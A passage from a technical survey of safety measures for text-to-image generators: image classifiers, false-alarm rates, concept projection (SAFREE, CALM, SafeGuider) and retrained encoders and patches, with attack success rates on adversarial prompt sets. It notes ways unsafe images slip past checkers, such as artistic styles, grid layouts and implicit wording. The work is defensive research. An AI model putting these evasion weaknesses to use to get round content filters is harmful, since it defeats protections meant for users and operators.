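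Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe images caught. For violence, ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 90.4%. LlavaGuard, an earlier open checker, caught every violent image under the same policy, but its precision was only 39.8%. Since 32% of the test images were violent, LlavaGuard must have flagged about seven in ten of the nonviolent ones.

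This was Google's own benchmark, built with the same image-generation pipeline as part of the training data. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of checkers from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, reports a different ranking. It rates each model by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, averaged over six sets of images. LlavaGuard scored 0.78 and ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.71. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.66 and its older Llama Guard 3 Vision 0.47, with almost no success at detecting weapons (0.0025). Ant Group's four-billion-parameter model led with 0.91. Its training data included the training portion of UnsafeBench, one of the six sets, but not the test portion. On that set, GuardReasoner-VL, a rival open checker, did better than all of Ant Group's models. Several of the six sets consist of ordinary photographs, so the ranking may not hold for generated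 images.

SingGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and the checker in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) all accept a policy written by the operator. The operator can therefore add a rule without retraining the model, but the models do not follow new rules reliably. When Ant Group changed the rules at test time, SingGuard was correct in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for a general-purpose vision-language model.

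### The same classifier on different images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with Stable Diffusion and similar models. The table gives F1 scores on sexual content for six of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Training images | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
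|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NSFW Detector and NudeNet were both less accurate on generated images than on real ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, was more accurate on them. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style, and unsafe images laid out as a grid of smaller pictures. To test this, they turned photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly into oil paintings or grids. The classifiers failed more often as the style became stronger or the grid became finer.

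This is a problem for VALOR, which redraws a failed image as an illustration as a last resort. If the redrawn image passes, it may be safer, or the checker may be worse at recognising nudity in illustrations.

These pictures come from an early generation of models, and it is hard to predict how a classifier trained on photographs would do on images from newer ones. It might do better if the images are more realistic, but newer models may also produce more content that the classifier never covered. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) found that existing detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar images, and that a widely used NSFW detector detected pornography well but violence poorly.

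General-purpose models cover more kinds of harm, but they cost more to run. In 2024, GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. The three people who labelled the images in UnsafeBench agreed only moderately about which were unsafe, which limits how well any classifier can score on it.

### One detector behind two kinds of generator

Leng and colleagues used the same NSFW detector to filter images from two diffusion models and five multimodal language models. They generated ten images per prompt, discarded those the detector flagged and used OpenAI's Moderation API to judge the rest. After filtering, the language models' images were nearly always less safe than the diffusion models'. On 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, between 10% and 37% of the language models' images were still unsafe, compared with 3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 1% for its faster Turbo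 version. They call the difference consistent, but there is one exception. On a set of 30 short prompts, 26.7% of images from Bagel, one of the language models, were unsafe, compared with 27.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The detector seems to work about as well on images from the newer kind of generator, the language model Janus Pro, as on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On a set of longer, more detailed prompts, filtering cut the unsafe share by about 30% for both, from 61% to 44% for Janus Pro and from 28% to 19% for Stable Diffusion. The detector let through more unsafe images from Janus Pro mainly because Janus Pro had made more of them.

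The detector made no difference for TokenFlow, another of the language models, with 30% of images unsafe both before and after filtering. Leng and colleagues mention elsewhere that TokenFlow cannot produce sexually explicit pictures, so its unsafe images must have been of other kinds, such as violence, which an NSFW detector tends to miss.

Some of the diffusion models' apparent safety also comes from their failure to produce coherent images. When Leng and colleagues examined images from 50 of the 4chan prompts, 80% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, with garbled text or meaningless patches. No language model exceeded 5%. Harmless versions of the same prompts gave nearly the same rates, so the unsafe wording did not cause the damage. The Moderation API classified almost all the damaged images as safe. A company that switches to a generator that handles language better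 may therefore see more unsafe output from the same users, even if its filter is just as accurate.

The choice of filter matters at least as much. On 400 images from these experiments, Stable Diffusion's old safety checker matched human reviewers' judgments 59% of the time, and the Moderation API matched them 89% of the time. Part of the gap is probably because the old checker mainly targets sexual content, while the reviewers also looked for violence, hate and other harms.

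### False alarms when unsafe requests are rare

Most test sets contain a large share of unsafe material, but requests to a real service may contain very little. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and a check flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

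If $p$ is the share of unsafe requests, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right at this detection rate. If 10% of requests were unsafe, the original check would do much better, with 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones.

A false positive rate of 5% is realistic for current checkers, and may even be low. ShieldGemma 2's precision and recall imply rates of 8% to 10% on Google's benchmark. On UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled under its own policies, the rate was 4% for violence and 11% for dangerous content. ShieldGemma 2's 80.3% precision for violence depends on a test set in which a third of the images were violent. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 8%. In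 practice it might not fall so far, since ordinary users' pictures are probably easier to judge than Google's test images.

Using both a prompt check and an image check can help or hurt, depending on how the operator combines them. Suppose both checks have the rates in the example and their mistakes are independent. If the operator blocks a request when either check flags it, the checks catch 99 of the 100 unsafe requests but also block about 965 harmless ones. If the operator blocks a request only when both flag it, they catch 81 unsafe requests and block about 25 harmless ones. Real checks often make the same mistakes, such as flagging both a prompt for a classical nude and the resulting picture, so requiring both flags would block more harmless requests than this estimate.

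When a check flags a harmless prompt by mistake, rewriting the prompt does less harm than refusing it, because the user still gets a picture, if not quite the one requested. Another option is to move the check inside the generator. *InGuard* (2026) reports that this interferes with fewer harmless requests than an outer guardrail does.

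## Can unsafe meaning be removed from the encoded prompt?

A service that runs its own generator can also alter the vectors that the text encoder produces before the generator uses them, without refusing the request. The usual approach treats a concept such as nudity as one or more directions in the vector space and subtracts the parts of the prompt's vectors that point in those directions.

### Orthogonal projection

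Suppose an operator encodes several unsafe terms, each as a single vector, and writes these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$. All the weighted sums of the columns, written $Cz$, form the unsafe subspace. The unsafe part of a token vector $p$ is the point $Cz$ that lies closest to $p$. At that point, the remainder $p - Cz$ is at right angles to every column of $C$:

$$C^{T}(p - Cz) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = (C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}p$$

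The unsafe part is therefore $Pp$, with

$$P = C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

Subtracting it leaves $(I - P)p$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

In a two-dimensional space with a single unsafe direction, $(1, 0)$, the projection sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. An unsafe word at $(0.96, 0.28)$ becomes $(0, 0.28)$ and loses most of its length. But a harmless word at $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0, 0.8)$, which shortens it by a fifth and turns it by about 37 degrees, because its meaning overlaps with the unsafe direction. The projection leaves a vector unchanged only if it is at right angles to everything on the list, and each new term usually adds another direction to subtract.

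### SAFREE, step by step

SAFREE limits this damage by projecting only the tokens that seem to carry the unsafe meaning. To find them, Yoon and colleagues leave out one token at a time. They average the vectors of all the tokens except token $i$, call the result $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and measure its distance from the unsafe subspace:

$$d_i = \lVert (I - P)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert$$

If the average moves away from the unsafe subspace when a token is missing, that token was pulling it closer. SAFREE flags token $i$ as a trigger if

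$$d_i > (1 + \alpha)\,\operatorname{mean}_{j \neq i}(d_j), \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

This test compares a prompt's tokens only with each other. If every word in a prompt were equally unsafe, all the distances would be the same and SAFREE would flag nothing. Each token also has less effect on the average in a long prompt, so it is less likely to exceed the 1% margin.

The next step replaces the vectors of the flagged tokens with

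$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P)\,p$$

and leaves the other tokens alone. The extra matrix $P_I$ projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own leave-one-out averages. Its purpose is to keep the altered vector close to what the user wrote, because an arbitrary replacement can spoil the picture. However, it can also bring back some of what the first projection removed. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prompt's space contains only multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second projection then moves $(0, 0.8)$ to $(0.384, 0.512)$, so the unsafe coordinate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.384 instead of to zero. A real prompt spans many more directions and should suffer less from this, but the formula does not guarantee a result at right angles to the unsafe terms.

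SAFREE then decides how many denoising steps should use the altered prompt:

$$t' = \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big), \qquad \gamma = 10$$

The more the projection changed the prompt, the larger $t'$ becomes. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, $t'$ always rounds to a value between 5 and 9. After that many steps, the generator returns to the original prompt. Yoon and colleagues used 100 steps in their speed tests, so the altered prompt applies to less than a tenth of such a run, presumably the beginning, when the composition takes shape.

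In its last step, SAFREE adjusts the latent features. It computes them under both the original and the altered prompt and splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies hold the overall layout, style and colour. Where a low frequency is stronger under the altered prompt, the formula multiplies it by a factor below 1. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite condition, so developers reimplementing this step should check the condition in the published code.

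Yoon and colleagues measured the separate contributions of these steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without protection, the attack success rate was 98.7% on P4D and 95.7% on MMA-Diffusion. The trigger search and projection alone lowered it to 41.7% and 59.7%. Replacing the flagged tokens with the vector for an empty prompt instead gave 43.0% and 51.2%. So finding the right tokens seems to provide most of the protection, and the projection mainly helps image quality, with an FID of 36.5 against 37.6. With the full method, the rates were 38.4% and 58.5%, so more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded. MACE lowered the rates much further, to 14.6% and 18.3%, but its CLIP score on harmless captions was 29.4, compared with 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unprotected model.

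The side effects of projection are clearer in tests with artists' styles. Yoon and colleagues used SAFREE to remove the style of Kelly McKernan, a living artist, and measured how much the pictures differed from the unprotected model's output on LPIPS, a scale of perceptual difference. The difference was 0.40 for pictures in McKernan's style and 0.39 for pictures in other artists' styles. UCE changed the other artists' pictures by only 0.03, but it failed to remove McKernan's style. Although SAFREE changed the other artists' pictures considerably, it mostly preserved their styles. GPT-4o, choosing from five candidates, identified these artists 78% of the time with SAFREE and 83% without it.

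### SAFREE on other image and video generators

Yoon and colleagues also attached SAFREE to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives attack success rates on four sets of adversarial prompts, including UnlearnDiffAtk, another published test set.

| Test set | SDXL | SDXL with SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 70.9% | 28.5% | 71.5% | 27.1% |
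| Ring-A-Bell | 53.2% | 24.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 50.1% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 16.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 34.5% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 30.2% |

Averaged over the four sets, SAFREE lowered the rate by 52% on SDXL and 53% on Stable Diffusion 3. The paper gives reductions of 48% and 47%, but these figures match the share that remained. The CLIP score stayed almost the same on SDXL and fell from 31.80 to 31.55 on Stable Diffusion 3. These are good results for a formula that was not refitted, but the protection is uneven. On Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE stopped only a third of the successful Ring-A-Bell prompts.

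For video, the researchers tested SAFREE on ZeroScope, which has a U-Net, and CogVideoX-5B, a diffusion transformer. They used 296 prompts from SafeSora, a set of unsafe requests for video generators, and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames of each result. With SAFREE, the share of videos judged unsafe for sexual prompts fell from 52% to 18% on ZeroScope and from 76% to 30% on CogVideoX. For violence it fell from 72% to 51% and from 80% to 59%, and for racism on CogVideoX only from 73% to 64%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 33 sexual prompts and 25 about terrorism, so one video shifts those results by three or four points. Even so, SAFREE clearly did better on sexual prompts than on violence. Violence takes many more forms, which a short list of terms may not cover.

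### One unsafe subspace for many kinds of harm

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how much unsafe terms have in common. They wrote and encoded 30 terms for each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. If the terms were alike, a few directions would cover them. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors fills, was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. Since there were only 210 terms, nearly every one added a direction of its own. CLIP's vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so subtracting 187 directions would remove about a quarter of the space.

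The unsafe categories also overlapped little with each other. Their subspaces were about as far apart as those of unrelated harmless categories, and much farther apart than those of groups of dog breeds, which served as a comparison. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six unsafe categories, it covered the one they left out far less well than those six, and including more directions did not close the gap. Projecting out sexual and violent terms is therefore unlikely to give much protection against, say, self-harm.

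Removing more directions also did more damage to harmless terms close to unsafe ones. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, and it recognised 94.5% of unseen unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms, but 27.0% of borderline terms from areas such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies. Projection also disturbed these borderline terms more than ordinary ones. This is the $(0.6, 0.8)$ problem in a real encoder. Park and colleagues report the same trends for T5 and for a larger CLIP-type encoder, so changing the encoder is unlikely to solve it.

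The researchers made these measurements on the vectors of single terms, applying the projection without any trigger search. SAFREE changes only flagged tokens, and only for a few steps, so it should do less harm to a complete prompt. But its trigger search depends on the same subspace and will miss whatever the list of terms doesn't cover. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with a more implicit unsafe meaning can still get through.

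Park and colleagues propose to give each unsafe term a harmless counterpart. Their method, CALM, compares the prompt's vector $x$ with an unsafe term $u$ and its counterpart $b$, after scaling all three to length 1:

$$m = x \cdot u - x \cdot b$$

A prompt about a boxing match may lie fairly close to a term for violence but even closer to its harmless counterpart, which makes $m$ negative. CALM combines these margins into a score for each category and leaves the prompt unchanged if no score is positive. Otherwise, it moves only the tokens on the unsafe side of a boundary, by the smallest amount needed to cross it. In a comparison with 16 directions per edit, choosing directions by category and counterpart preserved harmless terms better than subtracting a general unsafe subspace. CALM also corrects the denoiser's predictions during sampling, so its image results do not measure the effect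 of changing the prompt alone.

### SafeGuider's search for a safe encoding

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on the single vector that CLIP produces for the end-of-text token, rather than using an unsafe subspace. In every prompt examined with Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, this token gathered more attention from the rest of the prompt than any other token did. This is expected because CLIP gathers meaning towards the end of the sequence.

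The classifier, which the paper calls a recogniser, is a three-layer network that turns this vector's 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues trained it on about four fifths of a set of 19,860 prompts, 9,275 of them harmless. SafeGuider therefore requires training, although it leaves the generator unchanged.

A prompt with a safety score above 0.5 goes to the generator unchanged. For any other prompt, SafeGuider leaves out each token in turn and records how the score changes. It then looks for a combination of omissions that makes the prompt safe while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, so SafeGuider uses a beam search. The search keeps the six most promising candidates at each stage and stops after at most 25 stages. An acceptable candidate has a safety score of at least 0.8, and its end-of-text vector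 has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the original prompt. The generator receives the encoding of this reduced prompt.

The highest attack success rate that Qi and colleagues report for SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 5.48%, on I2P's sexual prompts. This is the share of prompts that its recogniser failed to flag, not the share of images that were unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service missed 91% of these prompts, and GuardT2I, another filter that works on the encoded prompt, missed 25%. The paper's 32% figure for ESD is a rate of unsafe images, so it cannot be compared with SafeGuider's 5.48%.

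Measuring the nudity that NudeNet detects in the images allows a fairer comparison with ESD. On the I2P prompts, SafeGuider removed 83.3% of the nudity detected in the unprotected model's images, and ESD removed 81.0%. On the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, SafeGuider removed 81.7% and ESD removed 59.0%. SafeGuider's main advantage over ESD is therefore its resistance to adversarial prompts, although almost a fifth of the detected nudity remained on those prompts.

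SafeGuider had almost no effect on harmless images. The CLIP score on COCO captions was 28.41 with and without it, and on another set of captions the score fell from 27.52 to 27.50. The recogniser wrongly flagged 0.15% of the COCO captions and 0.70% of the others, and nearly all the images from the remaining captions were unchanged. But few everyday captions concern gunshot wounds or boxing. Given Park and colleagues' result with borderline terms, a test on such prompts would be more informative.

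SafeGuider's main drawback is that it slows image generation. On average, an image took 65.0 seconds to generate without it and 76.9 seconds with it. The recogniser alone added only 0.04 seconds, so the search accounts for almost all of the extra 11.9 seconds. The search is slow because the text encoder has to run again for each candidate to produce a new end-of-text vector.

FLUX.1 uses both CLIP and T5. Qi and colleagues reused the recogniser they had trained for CLIP but had to train a new one for T5, after reducing its vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. The recognisers missed 6.44% of I2P's sexual prompts, slightly above the 5.48% maximum given in the paper's abstract, and 0.41% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. The CLIP score on harmless captions again stayed the same.

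### What a new text encoder changes

Projection works on any list of vectors, but methods also make assumptions about where in the list the meaning lies. CLIP passes a word's meaning on to later tokens, so projecting only the trigger token can leave traces in those tokens. In T5, traces can remain in earlier tokens as well. This may partly explain why, in tests by Zhou and colleagues, SAFREE reduced nudity detections by 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but by 64% on FLUX, though the two generators differ in many other ways.

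Zhou and colleagues' own method applies projection inside the attention layers and builds the unwanted concept's vector differently for each encoder. With CLIP, it represents a named character by the vector of the last word of the name. For a diffuse concept such as nudity, it averages the vectors from the last subject word to the end-of-text token. With T5, it averages the vectors of all tokens except padding and the end-of-text token, whatever the concept.

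Qi and colleagues found that the end-of-text token works as a summary in T5 as well. Their finding is compatible with leaving out T5's end-of-text token, because detecting a meaning and removing it are different tasks. T5's last token can contain enough information about the prompt for a classifier to judge it, while the other tokens carry the same information to the generator. This would also explain why Zhou and colleagues could not reliably remove a concept from FLUX by blanking that token. SafeGuider avoids the problem by dropping a word before the encoder can spread its meaning to other tokens.

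When the text encoder is a language model, the generator's software usually wraps the user's prompt in a chat template, with a system prompt of fixed instructions before it. *InGuard* applies a softened form of projection to five recent generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1. It changes only the vectors of the user's own words, leaving the template, system prompt and padding vectors unchanged so that the fixed instructions are not damaged. However, if the language model processes text from left to right, as most do, template tokens after the prompt can carry some of its meaning, and the projection would miss that part.

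The table shows what a developer can keep. The entries for SafeGuider with a language model are inferences from its design, because Qi and colleagues tested only CLIP-type encoders and T5.

| Step | Different CLIP-type encoder | T5 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE: list of unsafe terms | Keep the words, encode them again | Keep the words, encode them again | Keep the words, encode them again |
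| SAFREE: trigger search | Keep | Keep, but expect traces in other tokens | Restrict to the user's words |
| SAFREE: projection formula | Keep | Keep | Keep, for the user's words only |
| SafeGuider: recogniser | Train again | Train again | Train again, after choosing which token to use |
| SafeGuider: beam search | Keep, check thresholds | Keep, check thresholds | Keep, but each trial may take longer |

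As with Latent Guard, a developer could avoid retraining SafeGuider's recogniser by running CLIP separately. Qi and colleagues suggest this for new systems. The developer would then have to pass the reduced prompt to the generator as text, because a generator that uses T5 or a language model to encode prompts cannot use CLIP's vectors in place of its own.

The rest of SAFREE depends more on the sampler and the denoising network than on the encoder. The step rule applies the altered prompt for 5 to 9 steps, however long the run is. In a fast generator that needs only eight steps, the altered prompt would apply for most or all of them, so the developer would have to choose $\gamma$ again. The reweighting of latent features needs access to the network's internal features, which differ between a U-Net and a transformer. When Yoon and colleagues explain why SAFREE works across architectures, they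 credit the projection and the step rule and do not mention the reweighting.

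## Can a safety component trained once be reused in other generators?

A trained component is harder to move to another generator than a formula such as SAFREE's, because training fits its weights to one network. Researchers have still tried to reuse text encoders retrained to suppress unsafe meaning, as well as extra modules that correct the denoising network.

### A retrained CLIP encoder in FLUX

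HiRM, a method by Lee and colleagues, edits the first block of CLIP but measures the edit's effect at the last block. The researchers first tried pushing the first block's own output for nudity terms towards random vectors. This cut unsafe images on their subset of I2P from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Many concepts share the representations in the early layers, so distorting these directly also damages the images for harmless prompts. When the researchers moved the target to the last block, 2.5% of the images were unsafe and the CLIP score was 0.301.

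For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - c\,\hat{r}_t \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output at position $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ a random vector of length 1 and $c$ a constant, set to 500. The only training text is a list of nine nudity terms, and the image generator plays no part in the training.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the original CLIP in FLUX.1-dev with the retrained encoder. They compared the encoder with methods applied to FLUX itself, including Concept Ablation (CA), which trains the model to replace a concept with a more general one, and EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX. The table gives attack success rates. The Ring-A-Bell rates are averages over three sets of prompts of different lengths.

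| Method | Part changed | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.7% | 25.4% | 4.5% | 0.308 |
| CA | FLUX's denoiser | 9.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything | FLUX's denoiser | 26.7% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 0.305 |
| ESD | FLUX's denoiser | 35.8% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.307 |
| HiRM | CLIP | 40.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 0.308 |
| Diff-Q | CLIP | 57.9% | 12.2% | 4.4% | 0.306 |
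| UCE | FLUX's weights | 64.6% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 0.309 |

On FLUX, HiRM suppressed less nudity than the three methods fine-tuned on that model, though it came close to ESD and did not lower the CLIP score. This is a respectable result for a component that needed no work on FLUX, but it is much weaker than HiRM's result on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the method cut the Ring-A-Bell average from 93.7% to 0.7%.

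Diff-Q (Diff-QuickFix) also edits the first block of CLIP, by rewriting a single matrix with an exact formula. After the edit, about 5% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on FLUX 58% did, and the edit had almost no effect on I2P. A shared encoder therefore does not guarantee that an edit will transfer. One possible reason is that FLUX uses only CLIP's summary vector, which comes from the end of the encoder. HiRM trains the encoder's final output at every position, including the one that supplies the summary, whereas Diff-Q does not measure how its edit changes that output.

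### Why CLIP still matters when the generator also reads T5

A change to CLIP helps even though T5 still passes the whole prompt to FLUX, unsafe words included, because FLUX uses CLIP's summary vector in every block. Together with the step number, this vector determines how the block scales and shifts its features, so changing it can affect the whole picture at every step. If the summary vector no longer indicates nudity, the T5 vectors alone have to steer the image toward it.

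The results on I2P fit this explanation. HiRM reduced unsafe images by 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, and by 28% in FLUX. The reductions in FLUX were larger on the adversarial sets, at 54% for Ring-A-Bell and 62% for MMA-Diffusion. Researchers developed those sets when most open generators relied on CLIP, so their prompts may depend on it more than ordinary prompts do.

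A retrained CLIP can also supplement a method that changes the denoiser. When Lee and colleagues added HiRM to FLUX models already edited with ESD, the average success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks fell from 35.8% to 8.1%. If each method had independently stopped its usual share of prompts, about 16% would still have succeeded. Adding HiRM to EraseAnything lowered the average from 26.7% to 2.5%, but adding it to CA raised the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks from 3.2% to 4.4%.

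Separately trained parts can also interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues combined a CLIP encoder retrained against nudity with a U-Net edited to forget 50 celebrities. Those 50 stayed almost as unrecognisable as before, but a classifier's accuracy on celebrities the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. Lee and colleagues call the overall performance robust, which understates this loss.

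### Retraining every encoder

The obvious remedy for the gap that T5 leaves is to retrain T5 too. TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) retrains all of a generator's text encoders, each with its own *discriminator*, a small network that learns to tell the token vectors of unsafe prompts from those of similar safe ones, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". The encoder learns to make the two kinds of vectors indistinguishable, while a second loss keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original directions. The training set has only 250 pairs of prompts.

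*TEA* justifies this with an inequality:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D_{\text{unsafe}}, D_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $R$ is the probability that a prompt of the given kind leads to an unsafe image, and $D$ is the distribution of the encoded prompts. The last term ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best available classifier could separate encoded safe prompts from encoded unsafe ones. If no classifier can separate them, unsafe prompts are no more likely than safe ones to lead to an unsafe image.

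This also gives a reason to expect transfer, because two prompts with the same encoding should be equally safe in any generator that gets no other information about the prompt. But the inequality covers only prompts drawn from the same distributions as the ones being compared, so it gives no guarantee for adversarial prompts that differ from the training pairs. Training also makes the encodings harder to separate without necessarily making them identical.

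The discriminator examines every word of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 28.3% of MMA-Diffusion attack prompts succeeded when the researchers aligned only the words that named the concept, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every word.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, TEA lowered the average attack success rate over three adversarial sets from 42.8% to 7.5%, while SAFREE lowered it to 25.1%. TEA also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions more than SAFREE did, from 32.25 to 31.13 compared with 31.88. The researchers then loaded the retrained T5 and the smaller of the two retrained CLIP encoders into FLUX.1-dev, without training anything on FLUX. They judged the images with NudeNet and LlavaGuard, which rates an image against a safety policy.

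| Test set | NudeNet, original FLUX | NudeNet, with TEA | LlavaGuard, original FLUX | LlavaGuard, with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

Both detectors measured a clear improvement, but their estimates of the remaining unsafe content differ. The researchers found that some of the images NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard's figures are probably closer to what a person would call explicit, but even by those figures, a sixth of the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded. The paper gives no score for harmless images on FLUX, so the transfer's effect on them is unknown.

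DES, short for Distorting Embedding Space, retrains each encoder against a fixed target. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025), used 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the safe prompt whose vector $s^*$ is least similar to it. It then subtracts the direction of the vector $n$ for "nudity":

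$$t = s^{*} - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

The encoder learns to give the unsafe prompt a vector that points towards $t$. Other losses keep safe prompts near their original vectors and move "nudity" towards the vector for an empty prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DES lowered the average attack success rate from 78.0% to 0.5%. On FLUX.1, with CLIP and T5 trained separately, it lowered the rate from 56.4% to 8.9% according to the paper's detailed results, or to 9.5% according to its abstract.

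*TEA* reports a far worse result for DES on FLUX.1-dev, with an average of 31.8%. On Ring-A-Bell, DES scored 65.8% in *TEA* and 11.2% in Ahn and Jung's test. The choice of generator cannot easily explain the gap, because DES is trained without the generator. The two teams must have trained the encoders or judged the images differently. Even for unprotected FLUX, the published success rate on MMA-Diffusion is 25.4% in Lee and colleagues' paper, 36.4% in Ahn and Jung's, and 67.9% in *TEA*. HiRM's results on FLUX therefore cannot be ranked against those of TEA or DES.

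Retraining T5 also takes much longer than retraining CLIP. The 90-second training time that Ahn and Jung advertise is for the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. T5-XXL took 160 minutes for each of two passes through the data, or more than five hours in total, because it did not fit in the memory of their graphics card. They estimate that better hardware would make this 1.5 to 8 times faster. However, a developer only needs to retrain T5 once and can then use it in every generator that has the same T5.

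HiRM's retrained block could not be reused in a generator without a CLIP encoder, because it would have nothing to replace. If the generator encoded prompts with T5 alone, a developer could still use the T5 encoder from TEA or DES, provided the generator was trained with the same version of T5. That encoder might work better there, because T5 would be the only source of unsafe meaning. If the generator used a language model instead, the developer would have to repeat the training. The training procedures should in principle still work, since they need only prompts and the resulting vectors, but neither HiRM nor TEA reports a test on such a generator.

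### A trained copy of the U-Net

Safe-Control, by Meng and colleagues, is a retrained copy of the U-Net's encoding layers that corrects image features instead of text vectors. It adapts ControlNet, a technique for making a generator follow a sketch or a pose. The copy's output reaches the frozen U-Net through connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and gains influence only as it learns useful corrections.

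Meng and colleagues use written instructions because no picture represents "safety" in the way a sketch shows where the lines of a picture should go. For the prompt "a naked woman", the instruction might be "Put clothes on the person in the image"; for "a monkey", it is that no change is needed. A small cross-attention network combines the instruction with the noisy latent and passes the result to the copy.

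Training pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe image of a similar scene. In simplified notation, the loss is

$$\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta,\phi}\big(z_t,\, t,\, c_p,\, M(z_t, c_s)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the safe image, $z_t$ the resulting latent, $c_p$ the unsafe prompt, $c_s$ the instruction and $M$ the small network that combines it with the latent. Only $M$ and the copy's weights $\phi$ change, while the original weights $\theta$ stay frozen. This is the usual training objective of a diffusion model, except that the prompt describes something the image does not show. The copy therefore learns to steer the generator towards the clothed version. Ordinary captions with matching photographs teach it to leave harmless prompts alone.

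Meng and colleagues tested Safe-Control on six public generators, including Comic Diffusion, Deliberate and PerfectWorld, and found that it reduced unsafe images on all of them. The models differ widely in visual style, so the test shows that a patch can still work after hobbyists and companies fine-tune a base model. But all six have similar denoising networks, and shared origins may explain the strong result on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

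The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a similar architecture from that of a shared origin. The distinction matters because the copy adds its output to the original network's features, so those features must mean the same thing in the new model. A U-Net with the same shape trained from scratch would run with the patch without errors, but it might represent "bare skin" with quite different numbers.

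In the revised version of the paper, Meng and colleagues rename the method SafePatch and report results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Both models also have U-Nets, but the researchers trained a separate patch for each.

| Generator | Unsafe images on I2P, unprotected | With SafePatch | CLIP score, unprotected | With SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.8% | 1.5% | 31.25 | 31.32 |
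| SDXL | 12.4% | 0.8% | 34.58 | 34.35 |

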